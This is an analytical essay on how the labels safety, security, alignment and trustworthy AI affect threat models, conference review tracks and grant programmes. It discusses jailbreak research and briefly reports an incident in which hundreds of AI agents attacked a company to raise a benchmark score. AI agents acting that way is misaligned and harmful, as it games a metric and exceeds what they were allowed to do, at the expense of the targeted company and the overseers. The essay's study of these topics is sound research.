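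### Is the attacker realistic?

The two sides disagree most about threat models. Someone trying to get a banned photograph past a website's filter can crop it, mirror it or paste a caption across it, and has no reason to keep every pixel within 3% of its original value. The attacker is therefore too weak in the standard threat model, which imposes that limit. But researchers often assume that the attacker has a full copy of the model, which an ordinary user of the website does not have.

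Practitioners seem to share these doubts. *Ares* (2022), which presents a tool for simulating contests between attackers and defenders, says the usual threat model does not motivate people who build machine learning systems. It cites a survey in which most organizations had heard of adversarial examples but had no tools for dealing with them, and respondents found the subject "futuristic".

One defence of work on the small-change problem is that solving it is necessary, though not sufficient, for real security, since a model that an attacker can fool under tight restrictions is no safer without them. This is true, but it doesn't show that the small-change problem is the best place to start. If nearly all attackers of a filter use crops and captions, its developer may prevent more harm by dealing with those first.

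Safety researchers offer a different defence, that the attacker need not be a person. Hendrycks and colleagues compared a system that exploits errors in its reward to somebody searching for adversarial examples. Such a system has no wages to pay and isn't deterred by the threat of arrest, so what criminals find worthwhile is weak evidence of what it would do. The Hugging Face incident makes this argument much stronger than it was in 2022. Hundreds of agents attacked a company for a benchmark score, which a human criminal would have had little reason to do. The incident supports taking automated adversaries seriously, but it doesn't make a 3% limit on pixel changes any more realistic, because the agents made no such changes.

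### Why language models made the problems harder

The argument about realism changed when researchers moved from image classifiers to language models and dropped most of the artificial restrictions on attackers. Rando and colleagues argue that the resulting problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate. To support this, they present case studies of six topics, including jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce content its developer wants it to refuse.

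An attack on an image classifier succeeds if a small change to the image produces a wrong label, whereas a jailbreak succeeds if the model's answer is harmful, and "harmful" has no formal definition. The attacker's input also has no natural limit, because developers don't want the model to answer any input harmfully. By this standard, a user who pastes in a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it has carried out a successful attack if the model complies, though this reveals no new weakness. Researchers now also study attackers who retrain the model. This would have been pointless in image classification, since anybody who can retrain a classifier can simply make it inaccurate.

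These attackers are also harder to defend against. Text is made of separate words, not values that change gradually, so the step-by-step method that works on pixels works poorly on prompts. Rando and colleagues report that people still found stronger attacks than programs did. A researcher who tests a defence automatically therefore can't be confident that the test came close to the worst attack.

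Evaluation is difficult partly because researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. Suppose a set of attacks produces 100 harmful answers and the judge flags 80 of them. If a developer then adds a filter that works the same way as the judge, it blocks those 80, and the defence gets a perfect score although the other 20 still get through. A developer can also get a perfect score by making the model refuse everything, so researchers have to measure its usefulness too. Companies also often update their models without announcing it, so a second team may be unable to repeat the first team's experiment.

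In the invented test paper, the dialect result is therefore probably more durable than the adversarial one. Another team could give the same dialect requests to a different model and compare refusal rates. The adversarial result, which comes from reworded requests, depends on the adversary's skill, and a low success rate may only mean that nobody tried hard enough.

Rando and colleagues discuss the opposing view that these difficulties are a sign of health, because researchers have finally moved from toy problems to real ones. They accept that demonstrating an attack can be valuable even when nobody can define the harm precisely. They propose that each paper state whether it aims to expose a real vulnerability or to advance scientific understanding, and that readers judge it accordingly. This would settle much of the dispute about threat models, since a paper exposing a vulnerability needs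 a realistic attacker but not an exact definition of success, while one advancing scientific understanding needs the exact definition but can use an artificial attacker.

Their title claims more than they show. They concede that newer models may well be harder to attack on average but say that worst-case security has barely improved, and they present no new measurements of either. If researchers can't evaluate defences reliably, it is hard to tell whether there has been progress, but that doesn't show there has been none. Their argument does identify a drawback of the contact with safety research, though. Robustness researchers took on the broad goal that a model should do no harm, and lost the precise definition that had made their original problem attractive.

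### CSET's citation clusters

Toner and Acharya counted robustness as one of three areas of AI safety, and narrowed CSET's citation clusters down to the relevant ones in four steps:

1. They chose keywords for each area, using three documents that summarize AI safety research. The robustness keywords included "adversarial example", "safe exploration" and "machine learning security".
2. They selected clusters in which at least 5% of the papers contained a keyword and at least half were AI papers. There were 42.
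3. They read the titles of 20 to 30 papers from each cluster and kept the 13 clusters that seemed to be about a safety topic.
4. They read the titles and abstracts of a random sample from each of the 13 and dropped any cluster in which less than 40% of the papers seemed relevant. Eight remained.

| Area | Clusters | Papers | Estimated share of relevant papers in each cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 3 | 6,154 | 79% to 96% |
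| Interpretability | 2 | 5,004 | 79% to 86% |
| Reward learning | 3 | 4,039 | 56% to 81% |

Each estimate has a margin of about 10 percentage points. The range for reward learning is wide partly because the study gives two figures for one cluster, 81% in the main text and 56% in an appendix.

The eight clusters held 15,197 papers, less than 1% of the more than 1.9 million in all clusters mostly about AI. The largest, with 4,406 papers, was almost entirely about adversarial examples. The robustness clusters contained almost no papers from before 2014 and grew rapidly from about 2017. Toner and Acharya found robustness the clearest and most cohesive of the three areas. As a hypothesis to test, they suggested that the prestige of adversarial examples may have led researchers to neglect related problems.

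None of this shows whether the people who wrote those 4,406 papers think of themselves as safety researchers. Toner and Acharya took their categories from documents about AI safety and then searched for papers that matched, so any robustness research they found would be classified as part of AI safety. They warn that their results depend on judgement calls about what counts as safety.

However, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" fell outside the eight clusters. It was the second most cited work in a separate cluster of 1,268 papers about the risks and future of AI, together with books on superintelligence. Citation links apparently tied the paper, which set much of the safety agenda, more closely to those books than to research on adversarial examples, which suggests some distance between the communities. These citations date from around 2021, and they can't establish what researchers call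 their own work. An analyst could investigate that by asking the researchers or counting how many of their papers mention safety as a motive.

### Two government institutes drop "safety"

Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute in late 2023. Governments were then worried about bias against minorities as well as threats to civilization, according to *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025).

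On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications. His examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The UK government's press release also announced a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office.

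In Kyle's sense of "security", the institute would protect the public from people who misuse AI, whereas a traditional security team protects the AI from people who attack it. A fraudster may get a chatbot to write convincing letters without tampering with the chatbot's own systems. Work on jailbreaks fits both meanings, because someone who wants to misuse a model may first have to defeat its safeguards. AI Now, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, objected to another meaning, the use of advanced AI *for* defence. It took the institute's partnership with a Ministry of Defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to this use, and warned that the weaknesses of such systems could threaten national security.

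The government gave two accounts of what would change. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* quotes the government's statement that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". But Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change", as TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* reported. Both can be true only if bias had never been a large part of the work. The institute had previously counted bias as relevant to safety, so at least its stated scope narrowed. Meyer reported that the institute would drop disinformation too, though the sentence GovInsider quotes doesn't mention disinformation.

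Later work gives some support to the new description. In July 2026 OpenAI cited an evaluation by the institute which found that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol were increasingly able to sustain long, complex cyber operations, which fall within Kyle's list. But a single evaluation can't show how the institute divides its effort, or whether it would have done the same work under its old name. The government announced the name, the criminal misuse team and the exclusion of bias together, so any later change in the institute's research could be due to the new instructions and staff rather than the word "security".

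The American institute's future was in doubt at the same time. Meyer described reports in February 2025 that the Trump administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 employees of NIST, the institute's parent agency. The cuts targeted probationary employees, and most of the institute's staff were recent hires.

In June 2025 the Secretary of Commerce, Howard Lutnick, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *NIST Announcements*, a presentation by the agency's acting director (Burkhardt, 2025), describes the centre as industry's main point of contact within the government for testing and joint research on "harnessing and securing the potential of commercial AI systems". The centre would stay within NIST and keep working with the agency's other AI programmes. The presentation does not list any topics the centre would drop, although NIST had by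 then changed its agreement with outside researchers.

The invented test paper would fare differently under the two new names. Its result about adversaries could be offered to the British institute, but the institute excludes bias, so it would probably reject the dialect result unless the paper presented it as a way for criminals to get past the model's refusals. The American centre's description is broad enough for either result, provided that companies are interested in the tests.

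## Whether the label changes who reviews a paper

The idea that a safety paper could do better under a different name depends on four claims:

1. The authors can choose among several labels.
2. Their choice affects which people review the paper.
3. Those people judge the paper differently from the reviewers it would otherwise have had.
4. The difference is large enough to change whether the conference accepts the paper.

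The same results would support five titles for the invented test paper, so its authors have a choice. The other claims are less certain. How much the choice affects who reviews the paper depends on whether they are choosing a category within a conference, a special track with its own call for papers, or a different conference.

### Categories at NeurIPS and ICML

In 2023 NeurIPS grouped safety with fairness and privacy, so a study of models that deceive their overseers belonged in the same category as a study of biased loan decisions. ICML did not list safety among its examples of "Trustworthy Machine Learning", which left researchers submitting such a deception study to decide for themselves whether it fit that category.

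NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* lists 21 topics, and none of them mentions safety, alignment, fairness, privacy, robustness or security. The closest is "Socio-technical aspects of AI". The organizers also welcome interdisciplinary work that doesn't fit neatly into any of the topics.

Under this list, the test paper would have the same options whether its label was AI security or alignment. It could go under "Language and multimodal language models" because it tests a chat model, or under "Socio-technical aspects of AI" because the model protects some speakers less well than others. The choice would matter mainly through the area chair, since NeurIPS tries to give each area chair papers from a single subject area. In the language category, the paper would probably go to an area chair who mostly oversees work on how to build and train language models.

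The 2023 category could similarly have led to a fairness specialist overseeing the deception study. But software proposes most of the reviewers to area chairs, and if it compares texts, it will tend to suggest people who have written about deception, whatever category the authors picked.

### What the NeurIPS experiment shows

NeurIPS 2024 is the best-documented case of how the reviewer-matching software works. Its matching score did not include the subject area, so changing only a paper's category would not have changed any reviewer's matching score.

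Xu and colleagues compared two ways of using these scores to assign reviewers to papers. The standard algorithm picks the assignment with the highest total score, while the new one gives each possible paper-reviewer pair a probability and then draws the assignment at random.

| | Standard algorithm | New algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Total score, relative to the best possible | 100% | 98% |
| Pairs with some chance of a match | 62,916 | 191,266 |
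| Highest probability for any pair | 100% | 90% |

The new algorithm considered about three times as many pairs and lost only 2% of the total score. Across three draws, more than half of the matched pairs would have been different. Many papers must therefore have had several potential reviewers with almost equal scores.

This makes it plausible that a new title or abstract could change a paper's reviewers. Suppose a paper needs four reviewers, and the four with the highest text similarity score between 0.70 and 0.73. If a new abstract raises a fifth person's score from 0.69 to 0.71, that person may replace one of the four. However, their past papers would still resemble the submission about as closely as the other reviewers' papers do, so it is much easier to get a different reviewer than to get one from a different community.

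Bids, which also counted towards the score, could have had a larger effect. Most of the final matches had a "Very High" bid, and none had a negative one. A title with "alignment" may well have attracted bids from people who would have passed over the same paper with "trustworthy" in the title. Any such effect has probably weakened, because NeurIPS relied less on bids in 2025.

Xu and colleagues also compared subject areas and found no statistical difference in how well papers and reviewers matched. However, reviewers were generally less confident about papers in theoretical areas such as learning theory and causal inference, which the researchers suggest may be because these papers are harder to review. There were also too few reviewers in "Bandits" (the study of choosing repeatedly among options with unknown rewards), so each had notably more papers. The category an author selects can therefore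 be associated with a different kind of review, but this doesn't show that moving the same paper to another category would change its review.

The experiment varied the algorithm and kept the papers the same, so it didn't measure the effect of a label. Its results also may not apply to other conferences. *A Gold Standard Dataset for the Reviewer Assignment Problem* reported in 2023 that NeurIPS, ICML and ACL, a leading conference on language processing, each used a different algorithm to compute text similarity, and that the differences in their performance were not well understood. The same abstract might therefore go to security researchers at one conference but not at another.

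### AAAI's special track and its three names

The label has a more formal role at AAAI because it has a special track for safety research. The track has changed its name twice. AAAI numbers its conferences by year, so AAAI-23 is the 2023 conference.

| Conference | Name of the track | Acronyms in the call | Chairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI-23 | Safe and Robust AI | SRAI | Chuchu Fan, Ashkan Jasour, Reid Simmons |
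| AAAI-24 | Safe, Robust and Responsible AI | SRRAI, with SRAI in the keywords | The same three, Tatsunori Hashimoto, Balaraman Ravindran |
| AAAI-25 | AI Alignment | AIA, with SRRAI in the submission rules | Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Lindsay Sanneman, Cem Anil, Joe Benton, Yoshua Bengio |
| AAAI-26 | AI Alignment | AIA | Hadfield-Menell, Sanneman, Sarath Sreedharan |
| AAAI-27 | AI Alignment | AIA | Hadfield-Menell, Mitchell Gordon |

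A leftover acronym helps to show that this is one track with three names. AAAI's *Call for the Special Track on AI Alignment*, written for AAAI-25, does not mention a predecessor, but its limit on submissions per author refers to "two special tracks (AISI and SRRAI)". AISI is the track on AI for social impact, and SRRAI is the previous year's track on safe, robust and responsible AI. In the proceedings, AAAI (2025) named only two special tracks, social impact and alignment. The alignment track had therefore replaced SRRAI, and whoever adapted the rules had apparently missed the old acronym. AAAI (2025) corrected it in the call for AAAI-26.

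### How the topics changed

AAAI's *Call for Papers for the Special Track on Safe and Robust AI* drew mainly on engineering. Its nine topics included safe control, decisions under uncertainty and formal methods (mathematical techniques for proving that a system meets a specification). *AAAI-23 Special Track on Safe and Robust AI* (Jasour, 2022) also invited work that uses AI to make other systems safe. The safety-helmet detector that Probasco and colleagues gave as an example of a misleading keyword match might have qualified for the track.

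AAAI's *Call for the Special Track on Safe, Robust and Responsible AI* kept all nine topics and added three: transparency and explainability, fairness in decision making, and problems specific to generative AI, such as made-up facts and toxic output. In this case, the new word in the name reflected a broader scope.

For AAAI-25 the organizers replaced the whole list. The eight new topics were value alignment, scalable oversight, robustness and security, interpretability, governance, superintelligence, evaluation and public participation. Formal methods and fairness were no longer separate topics, although the governance topic mentioned "fairly distributed societal risks". The list also admitted work outside machine learning, which the name "ML safety" tends to exclude.

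The topics stayed the same for AAAI-26 but changed again for AAAI-27, this time under the name used since AAAI-25. AAAI (2026) replaced "superintelligence" with recursive self-improvement and automated AI research, which covers systems that take part in building their successors. The list grew to ten topics, and the number of keywords authors can choose from rose from 12 to 22, with new ones for prompt injection, manipulation and sycophancy, and pluralistic alignment.

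### What reviewers in the alignment track look for

For AAAI-23 and AAAI-24 the organizers expected a fundamental contribution that also applied to the complexity and uncertainty of the real world. Since AAAI-25 they have given reviewers four criteria:

- The paper addresses a problem central to developing safe and secure AI systems that are aligned with human values.
- It engages with previous work in the field of AI alignment.
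- It has a new method, perspective or analysis.
- Its evaluation is good enough to show that the approach helps to achieve or understand alignment.

For AAAI-27 they added a fifth, which rewards a rigorous study, dataset, benchmark or tool that other researchers can build on. For studies with human participants, reviewers also consider whether the design is appropriate.

The main call for AAAI-27, *Main Technical Track*, confirms that the special tracks use a different rubric. Reviewers in the main track judge significance, novelty, soundness, relevance to AAAI and clarity. The organizers prefer work of interest beyond a single sub-area to small advances within a narrow one.

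The largest difference is in the literature an author has to know. Suppose a security researcher submits a paper on a strong new attack on chat models and cites only other attacks. A main-track reviewer has no particular reason to object, but a reviewer in the alignment track could mark the paper down under the second criterion. A careful experiment on one method of scalable oversight might seem too narrow for the main track but suit the alignment track well.

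The procedure may differ too. In the main track, AAAI can reject a paper after two human reviews, in an early phase that ends on 24 September 2026. The alignment track's timetable lists no date for early rejections, and its deadline for full papers is more than three weeks after the main track's. But the main call says that all papers follow the same reviewing schedule. AAAI does not transfer papers between tracks, so authors who change their minds have to withdraw the paper and submit it again.

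Criteria matter only if reviewers apply them, and there is little evidence on whether they do. AAAI (2026) lists the papers in the AAAI-26 alignment track, which include a benchmark of Chinese essay writing and a system that explains melanoma diagnoses. The connection to alignment isn't obvious from their titles, though the papers may well explain it. Either the reviewers were lenient about relevance or they understood alignment very broadly.

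It is also unclear from the calls whether the special track's ordinary reviewers came from a separate pool or handled main-track papers too. The track did have some senior reviewers of its own. All five chairs changed when it became "AI Alignment", and the new group included two employees of Anthropic. According to Lancaster University's *Fourty-Seventh AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence (AAAI-26)*, one researcher served as an area chair specifically for the alignment track.

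### Did the new name attract different papers?

Readers can roughly compare the accepted papers from before and after the name changed to "AI Alignment". AAAI (2024) lists the papers from the last year of the old name, and AAAI (2025) lists those from the first year of the new one.

| Conference | Papers in the track | Titles with a form of "align" | Titles that mention language models |
|---|---|---|---|
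| AAAI-24 | 109 | 2 | 9 |
| AAAI-25 | 66 | 19 | 20 |
| AAAI-26 | 106 | 40 | 51 |

Only one of the two "align" titles at AAAI-24 used the word in a sense related to safety. The other was about explanations that point to the wrong part of an image. A year later, the share of titles with "align" had risen from 2% to 29%, but the share that mentioned language models had also risen, from 8% to 30%. Researchers often call the tuning of language models "alignment", so the growth in papers on these models would probably have put "alignment" in more of the track's titles whatever the track was called.

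The number of papers is no better as evidence. It fell by 39% when the name changed, then rose by 61% at AAAI-26, when the name, topics and criteria were the same as the year before. Changes of this size can happen without a change of label, so the fall doesn't show that the new label put people off. The counts also include only accepted papers, so they don't show how many people submitted or what share of them succeeded.

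Some of the research continued under the new name. Matthias König and Holger Hoos had a paper on choosing robust neural networks in the AAAI-24 track. At AAAI-25, they and Konstantin Kaulen had a paper on verifying neural networks in the alignment track, which accepted at least two other verification papers even though formal methods were not listed among the new topics. These are only the accepted papers, though, and other verification researchers may have seen the word "alignment" and submitted elsewhere.

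Fairness papers may show an effect in the other direction. Five titles at AAAI-24 used some form of "fair" in the ethical sense, one did at AAAI-25, and none did at AAAI-26. The AAAI-26 track still included papers on bias against stigmatized groups and on bias in image generation. Authors may have described similar concerns in different words, or fairness researchers may have submitted to the social impact track instead.

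The papers most likely to have been attracted by the new track are those on governance and on theories of control. AAAI-25 had an article on how cheaper computation spreads AI capabilities, and another, co-authored by Stuart Russell, on when a machine would let a person switch it off. AAAI-26 had a proposal for reporting harms caused by general-purpose AI. The governance articles fit a topic that the organizers introduced with the alignment track, and would have been hard to place under safe control or formal methods. But the topic list probably mattered more than the name. The same authors might have submitted if the organizers had kept the name "Safe, Robust and Responsible AI" and added governance to the list.

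### Where NeurIPS uses "responsible" and "ethics"

Two procedures at NeurIPS sound as if they give responsible AI research its own reviewers, but neither does.

NeurIPS (2026) announced that every dataset submitted to its Evaluations and Datasets track must come with "Responsible AI" metadata. Authors provide it in the dataset's Croissant file, which describes the dataset in a standard machine-readable format. The aim is to improve transparency and the responsible use of datasets.

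The requirement applies to everyone who submits a dataset to the track. A team that submitted the test paper's harmful requests there as a dataset, with a plain, a reworded and a dialect version of each, would have to fill in the fields even if it called the work AI security. Here "responsible AI" is the name of a form that everyone submitting a dataset completes, so it doesn't sort papers into groups or send them to particular reviewers.

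The other procedure is ethics review, which NeurIPS describes as a second round held mainly when a programme committee member flags a concern. Ethics reviewers take up to five papers each, assess risks and harms against the conference's code of ethics, and suggest changes to reduce them.

Only the main programme committee, not the ethics reviewers, decides which papers are accepted. In rare cases, though, it has rejected papers for gross violations of the code after considering the ethics reviewers' advice. The authors received detailed guidance and an invitation to revise and resubmit.

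Possible harm triggers the extra round, regardless of the paper's label. The test paper could go to ethics reviewers because it explains how to get past a model's refusals, and they might suggest leaving out the most effective wordings. They could suggest this whether the title contained "alignment" or "trustworthy". The ordinary reviewers also have to take the code of ethics into account, so an author can't avoid these questions by presenting a paper as purely technical.

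### Four routes for the test paper

The test paper has two main results, one about an adversary's rewordings and one about a minority dialect. It could go to a general conference, AAAI's alignment track, SaTML or FAccT.

| Route | What the organizers want | What the authors would put first |
|---|---|---|
| AAAI-27 main track | Significant, new and sound work of interest beyond one sub-area | A general finding about how models trained to refuse respond to unfamiliar wording |
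| AAAI-27 alignment track | A central alignment problem, knowledge of the alignment literature, a good evaluation and something reusable | The gap between what the developer intended and what the model does |
| SaTML | Work on the security, privacy and fairness of learning systems | The attack, and who could carry it out |
| FAccT | Work on fairness, accountability and transparency, from law and policy to system development | The dialect speakers who get less protection |

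In AAAI's main track, the biggest risk is that a reviewer sees the paper as just another test of a single chat model. The authors would want to repeat the experiment on several models and explain *why* the dialect gets past the refusals. At NeurIPS they would need to do much the same, after choosing between the language and socio-technical topics.

The adversarial half of the paper fits the alignment track easily. AAAI's topics for 2027 include how jailbreaks remove a model's safety properties, and its keywords include robustness. The dialect half is harder to fit because fairness isn't on the list. The authors could connect it to the first topic, which is how to align a system with a diverse set of human preferences. If dialect speakers helped to write the requests, "Participation" would be a suitable keyword, but reviewers would also consider whether the study was appropriately designed.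 Publishing the requests would help with the fifth criterion.

SaTML covers both security and fairness, so both halves would be in scope. Its reviewers would probably want a threat model, including what the adversary knows about the chat model and how many attempts they get. An author who had seen the dialect only as a fairness problem would also have to test what happens when an adversary uses it deliberately.

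At FAccT, the dialect would probably matter more than the adversary's rewordings, which would mostly be a point of comparison. Reviewers there could reasonably ask which dialect the authors studied, whether its speakers took part, how the weaker protection has harmed them and what the company should do about it. A version written for SaTML would answer few of these questions and might seem careless about the dialect's speakers.

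The authors would end up writing four different papers, one for each route, with the same core results. The introductions, the related work and probably some of the experiments would differ, so if SaTML accepted one version and the alignment track rejected another, nobody could say whether the label was responsible.

### The experiment that nobody seems to have run

No one seems to have submitted the same work under different labels and compared what happened. Conference rules make this hard for authors to do. AAAI treats near-duplicate submissions as an ethics violation, including cosmetic rewrites that give authors several chances, and the penalties range from immediate rejection to a ban of several years. NeurIPS doesn't allow authors to submit a paper to more than one track.

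Conference organizers could run part of the experiment without affecting any real paper. After NeurIPS 2024, Xu and colleagues ran the standard algorithm on the same data to see which reviewers it would have chosen. Anyone with such data could change the labels in a sample of titles and abstracts, recompute the text similarity, and count how many assigned reviewers change. They would have to compare this count with the number that change between two random draws when the text stays the same. To test the label's effect on bids as well, they could show a random half of the reviewers one version of a paper's title and the rest another.

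Finding out whether the label changes the decision would be much harder. The organizers would have to assign labels at random, have a separate group of reviewers judge each version, and find authors willing to take part. If a conference accepted 25% of papers under one label and 30% under another, they would need about 1,250 papers under each label to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards. NeurIPS, which had more than 21,000 submissions in 2025, is large enough.

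## Which grants each label opens or closes

Authors who get unsuitable reviewers at one conference can usually try another within a few months. Grant applicants often have fewer chances, because a funding programme may hold only one or two rounds before it ends. Wording can affect who gets the money in three ways:

- *Formal scope*: The limits in a solicitation depend on what a project does, so a new title shouldn't bring in research that the funder has excluded.
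- *Choice of panel*: A project that fits two programmes will meet different staff and reviewers in each, and they may judge it differently.
- *Political screening*: Officials may look for particular terms and treat a proposal differently because it contains them, whatever the project is about.

The best evidence is about formal scope, because funders publish it. They usually keep reviewers' names secret, and officials can screen for particular words without announcing it, so a solicitation alone doesn't reveal how much the reviewers or any screening mattered.

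### A safety programme without the word "alignment"

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) ran a grant programme for safety research with two philanthropic funders, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. NSF's solicitation *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) called for foundational research on building learning-enabled systems that people can be highly confident are safe. A learning-enabled system is any system with a machine learning component, such as a car whose vision software learned from photographs of roads.

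NSF planned to spend $10 million in each of the fiscal years 2023 and 2024, with deadlines on 26 May 2023 and 16 January 2024. Smaller "Foundation" projects could receive up to $800,000 over at most three years, and larger "Synergy" projects between $800,001 and $1.5 million over at most four. NSF expected to fund up to five smaller and four larger projects at each deadline, for a total of $10 million per deadline if every project received the maximum.

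Each proposal needed four sections with fixed headings, and NSF would return it without review if one was missing.

| Section | What applicants had to write |
|---|---|
| Components | What the parts of the system are and why they suit it |
| Rationale | What "safe" means for the whole system, in plain language, and why this matters |
| Safety Plan | Which conditions the safety claim assumes, and how to establish how far the system has the safety properties |
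| Validation | How to test that these techniques work, through simulation, prototypes and real systems |

A Synergy project also had to include an experiment on an actual learning-enabled system. These requirements suited researchers who already write specifications and test systems against them, such as control engineers. Someone whose work is mostly conceptual would have struggled to fill in the last two sections.

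NSF excluded proposals that applied existing machine learning methods without considering safety characteristics such as robustness, and proposals about learning-enabled systems that did not also focus on the systems' safety. It also excluded projects that would increase safety mainly as a side effect of improving standard measures, such as accuracy. A year later, Ren and colleagues measured a similar problem in safety benchmarks. NSF also excluded research on securing learning-enabled systems against adversaries.

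The solicitation gives no reason for excluding adversaries. NSF already had a programme called Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace, so it may have wanted to avoid funding the same research twice.

The undesirable behaviours listed in the solicitation include "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is close to what many safety researchers mean by misalignment. But the solicitation never uses the word "alignment", so anyone searching for funding by that word would have missed it.

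Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the programme, as part of its work on potential risks from advanced AI. The solicitation does not mention human extinction, and its examples of high-stakes uses include medicine, criminal justice and finance. NSF was therefore already accepting safety proposals that do not mention catastrophe, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini later asked funders to do. NSF made the decisions, though Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could observe the review process and read anonymous copies of the reviews.

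### The first eleven projects

NSF announced $10.9 million for 11 projects in the first round, slightly more money and two more projects than it had planned for a single year.

Most of the projects concern robots, vehicles, power systems or reinforcement learning. For example, Princeton researchers proposed a supervisor that watches an autonomous robot and intervenes when its actions become unsafe. Only two of the 11 summaries are clearly about generative AI. One is a Harvard project on mathematical assurances that such systems will not stray from their intended behaviour in the "near and long term".

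This mix is closer to the topics of AAAI's original track on safe and robust AI than to those of its later alignment track. The emphasis on specifications and guarantees may have attracted engineers and deterred people in the safety community, or NSF may have received many proposals from both groups and preferred the engineers'. The list of winners doesn't show which explanation is right, because it omits unsuccessful applicants.

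Two of the projects show that NSF did not enforce its scope by searching for forbidden words. A University of Virginia project has "adversarial" in its title, although NSF had excluded research on adversaries. Its "adversarial scenarios" are rare but realistic situations, rather than attacks, that may cause an autonomous vehicle to fail. The researchers use them to find and repair faults in the vehicle's software.

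The other is a project at the University of California, Los Angeles and the University of Illinois that, according to its summary, is meant to prevent bias and discrimination and to align AI systems with human values. The solicitation did not include either goal in those words. The summary comes from a news release, so the researchers may have described the project differently in their application.

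### Five proposals under the same rules

The following proposals show where the programme's boundaries lay. The verdicts on them are interpretations of the published text, and an NSF programme officer could have decided a close case differently.

Suppose a team wants to build a chest X-ray model that detects scans from a kind of machine absent from its training data. This project is clearly in scope, because the solicitation calls for better ways to monitor systems for unexpected hazards and counts unjustified confidence about unfamiliar inputs as a failure. NSF also funded a University of Wisconsin-Madison project on detecting unusual data. The team would still have to make its claim precise, for example by promising to flag at least 95% of scans from unfamiliar machines and no more than 5% of other scans.

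Suppose the team instead wants to protect the model from an attacker who slips mislabelled scans into its training data. This is out of scope because it is research on securing a system against an adversary. But tired radiologists also mislabel scans, and the solicitation counts "reliability under human error" as a notion of safety. A method that works when up to 5% of the labels are wrong, whichever they are, protects against both the attacker and the radiologists. The team could honestly propose it as protection against mistakes and leave out the experiments with an attacker. The team couldn't do this with a method that only looks for traces typical of an attack.

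An audit of whether a bank's lending model discriminates against minorities would probably fail. NSF wanted general theories and methods that go beyond a particular case, as well as advances in how people design safe systems, and an audit of one bank offers neither. The prospects are better for a general method of establishing how much a model discriminates, combined with a way to build models that discriminate less. Its authors would have to explain why discrimination is a safety failure, since bias is not among the notions of safety that NSF listed. (That list was not exhaustive.)

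A project on preventing unintended goals fits the solicitation's example of a silent failure. However, the required sections made applicants state precisely what safe behaviour is, and a system often pursues an unintended goal because nobody managed to state the intended one. Applicants could avoid this difficulty by experimenting on a simple case in which they know the intended goal. For example, they could train a robot to put red cups on a shelf, using training data in which every red cup is also small, and then test whether it shelves large red cups or small cups of other colours. They would also have to argue that the method works for systems whose goals are harder to state.

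To qualify for the NSF grant, the project behind the invented test paper would have to leave out half of its research. Its work on an adversary who rewords harmful requests is out of scope, but the dialect result could qualify as a failure on inputs unlike the training data. The researchers would also need a fix that does more than improve the model's general language ability, because NSF excluded safety gains that come mainly from better standard performance.

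### Four programmes under other labels

Funders have used the other labels too. NSF and Amazon ran a programme called Fairness in AI. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organization, called for proposals on the science of trustworthy AI. The UK AI Security Institute set up a fund called the Alignment Project with governments, companies and philanthropists. Foresight Institute's *Secure AI Grant* offers smaller sums, typically between $10,000 and just over $300,000, to individuals, teams and organizations.

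| Funder and programme | Total | Maximum per project | Deadline | Open in October 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF and Amazon, Fairness in AI | $7.6 million expected in the 2021 call | $1 million | 3 August 2021 | No |
| Schmidt Sciences, Science of Trustworthy AI | Not stated in the call | No firm limit; the upper tier is "$1M-5M+" | 17 May 2026 | No |
| UK AI Security Institute and partners, Alignment Project | Over £27 million in round one | £1 million | 10 September 2025 for round one | Round one closed; round two planned for summer 2026 |
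| Foresight Institute, Secure AI Grant | $4.5-5.5 million a year | No fixed limit | End of each quarter | Yes |

These sums cover different periods, so they don't measure how much money is available under each label. For a researcher seeking a grant in October 2026, the deadlines mattered more than the labels. The dialect result, for instance, fits Fairness in AI better than any of the other programmes, but that programme's last deadline had passed five years earlier.

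Fairness in AI, a grant program funded by the National Science Foundation (NSF) and Amazon, covered much of what other institutions call responsible AI. Its topics included transparency, accountability, inclusivity and participatory design, in which the people a system affects help design it. The engineering society ASME reported in *National Science Foundation and Amazon Team up to Pursue Fairness* that NSF and Amazon would each commit up to $10 million over three years. For the 2021 call, NSF expected to make 10 to 12 awards of at least $600,000 each, and Amazon had no part in choosing them.

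The programme was narrower than the label "responsible AI". NSF required every project to have fairness as its clear motive, to include computational innovation and to have a lead researcher with expertise in computer science. A law professor who wanted to study who is liable for a biased decision would therefore have needed a computer scientist to lead the project and a computational innovation to propose. Although most lists of trustworthy AI include both privacy and fairness, NSF directed proposals centred on new methods of differential privacy (the kind of protection in the earlier hospital example) to a different programme, Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace.

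### "Trustworthy" in the title, misalignment in the text

Schmidt Sciences' call mostly asks for research that the safety community calls alignment, although its title suggests a list of properties such as privacy and fairness. *The Science of Trustworthy AI*, the research agenda behind the call, uses misalignment as its "unifying lens". It sets three aims, none of them about privacy or fairness: to explain and forecast misalignment in the most advanced systems, to develop measurements and remedies that still work in new conditions, and to oversee systems that are better than people at the task in question. The last aim also covers risks from several AI systems interacting.

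The agenda's examples include sycophancy, deceptive behaviour and specification gaming, which is much the same as reward hacking. Schmidt Sciences also advertised the call on LessWrong, a forum that many in the safety community use. Judging the call by its title could lead a trustworthy-ML researcher who studies privacy to waste weeks on it, or an alignment researcher to miss a grant of several million dollars.

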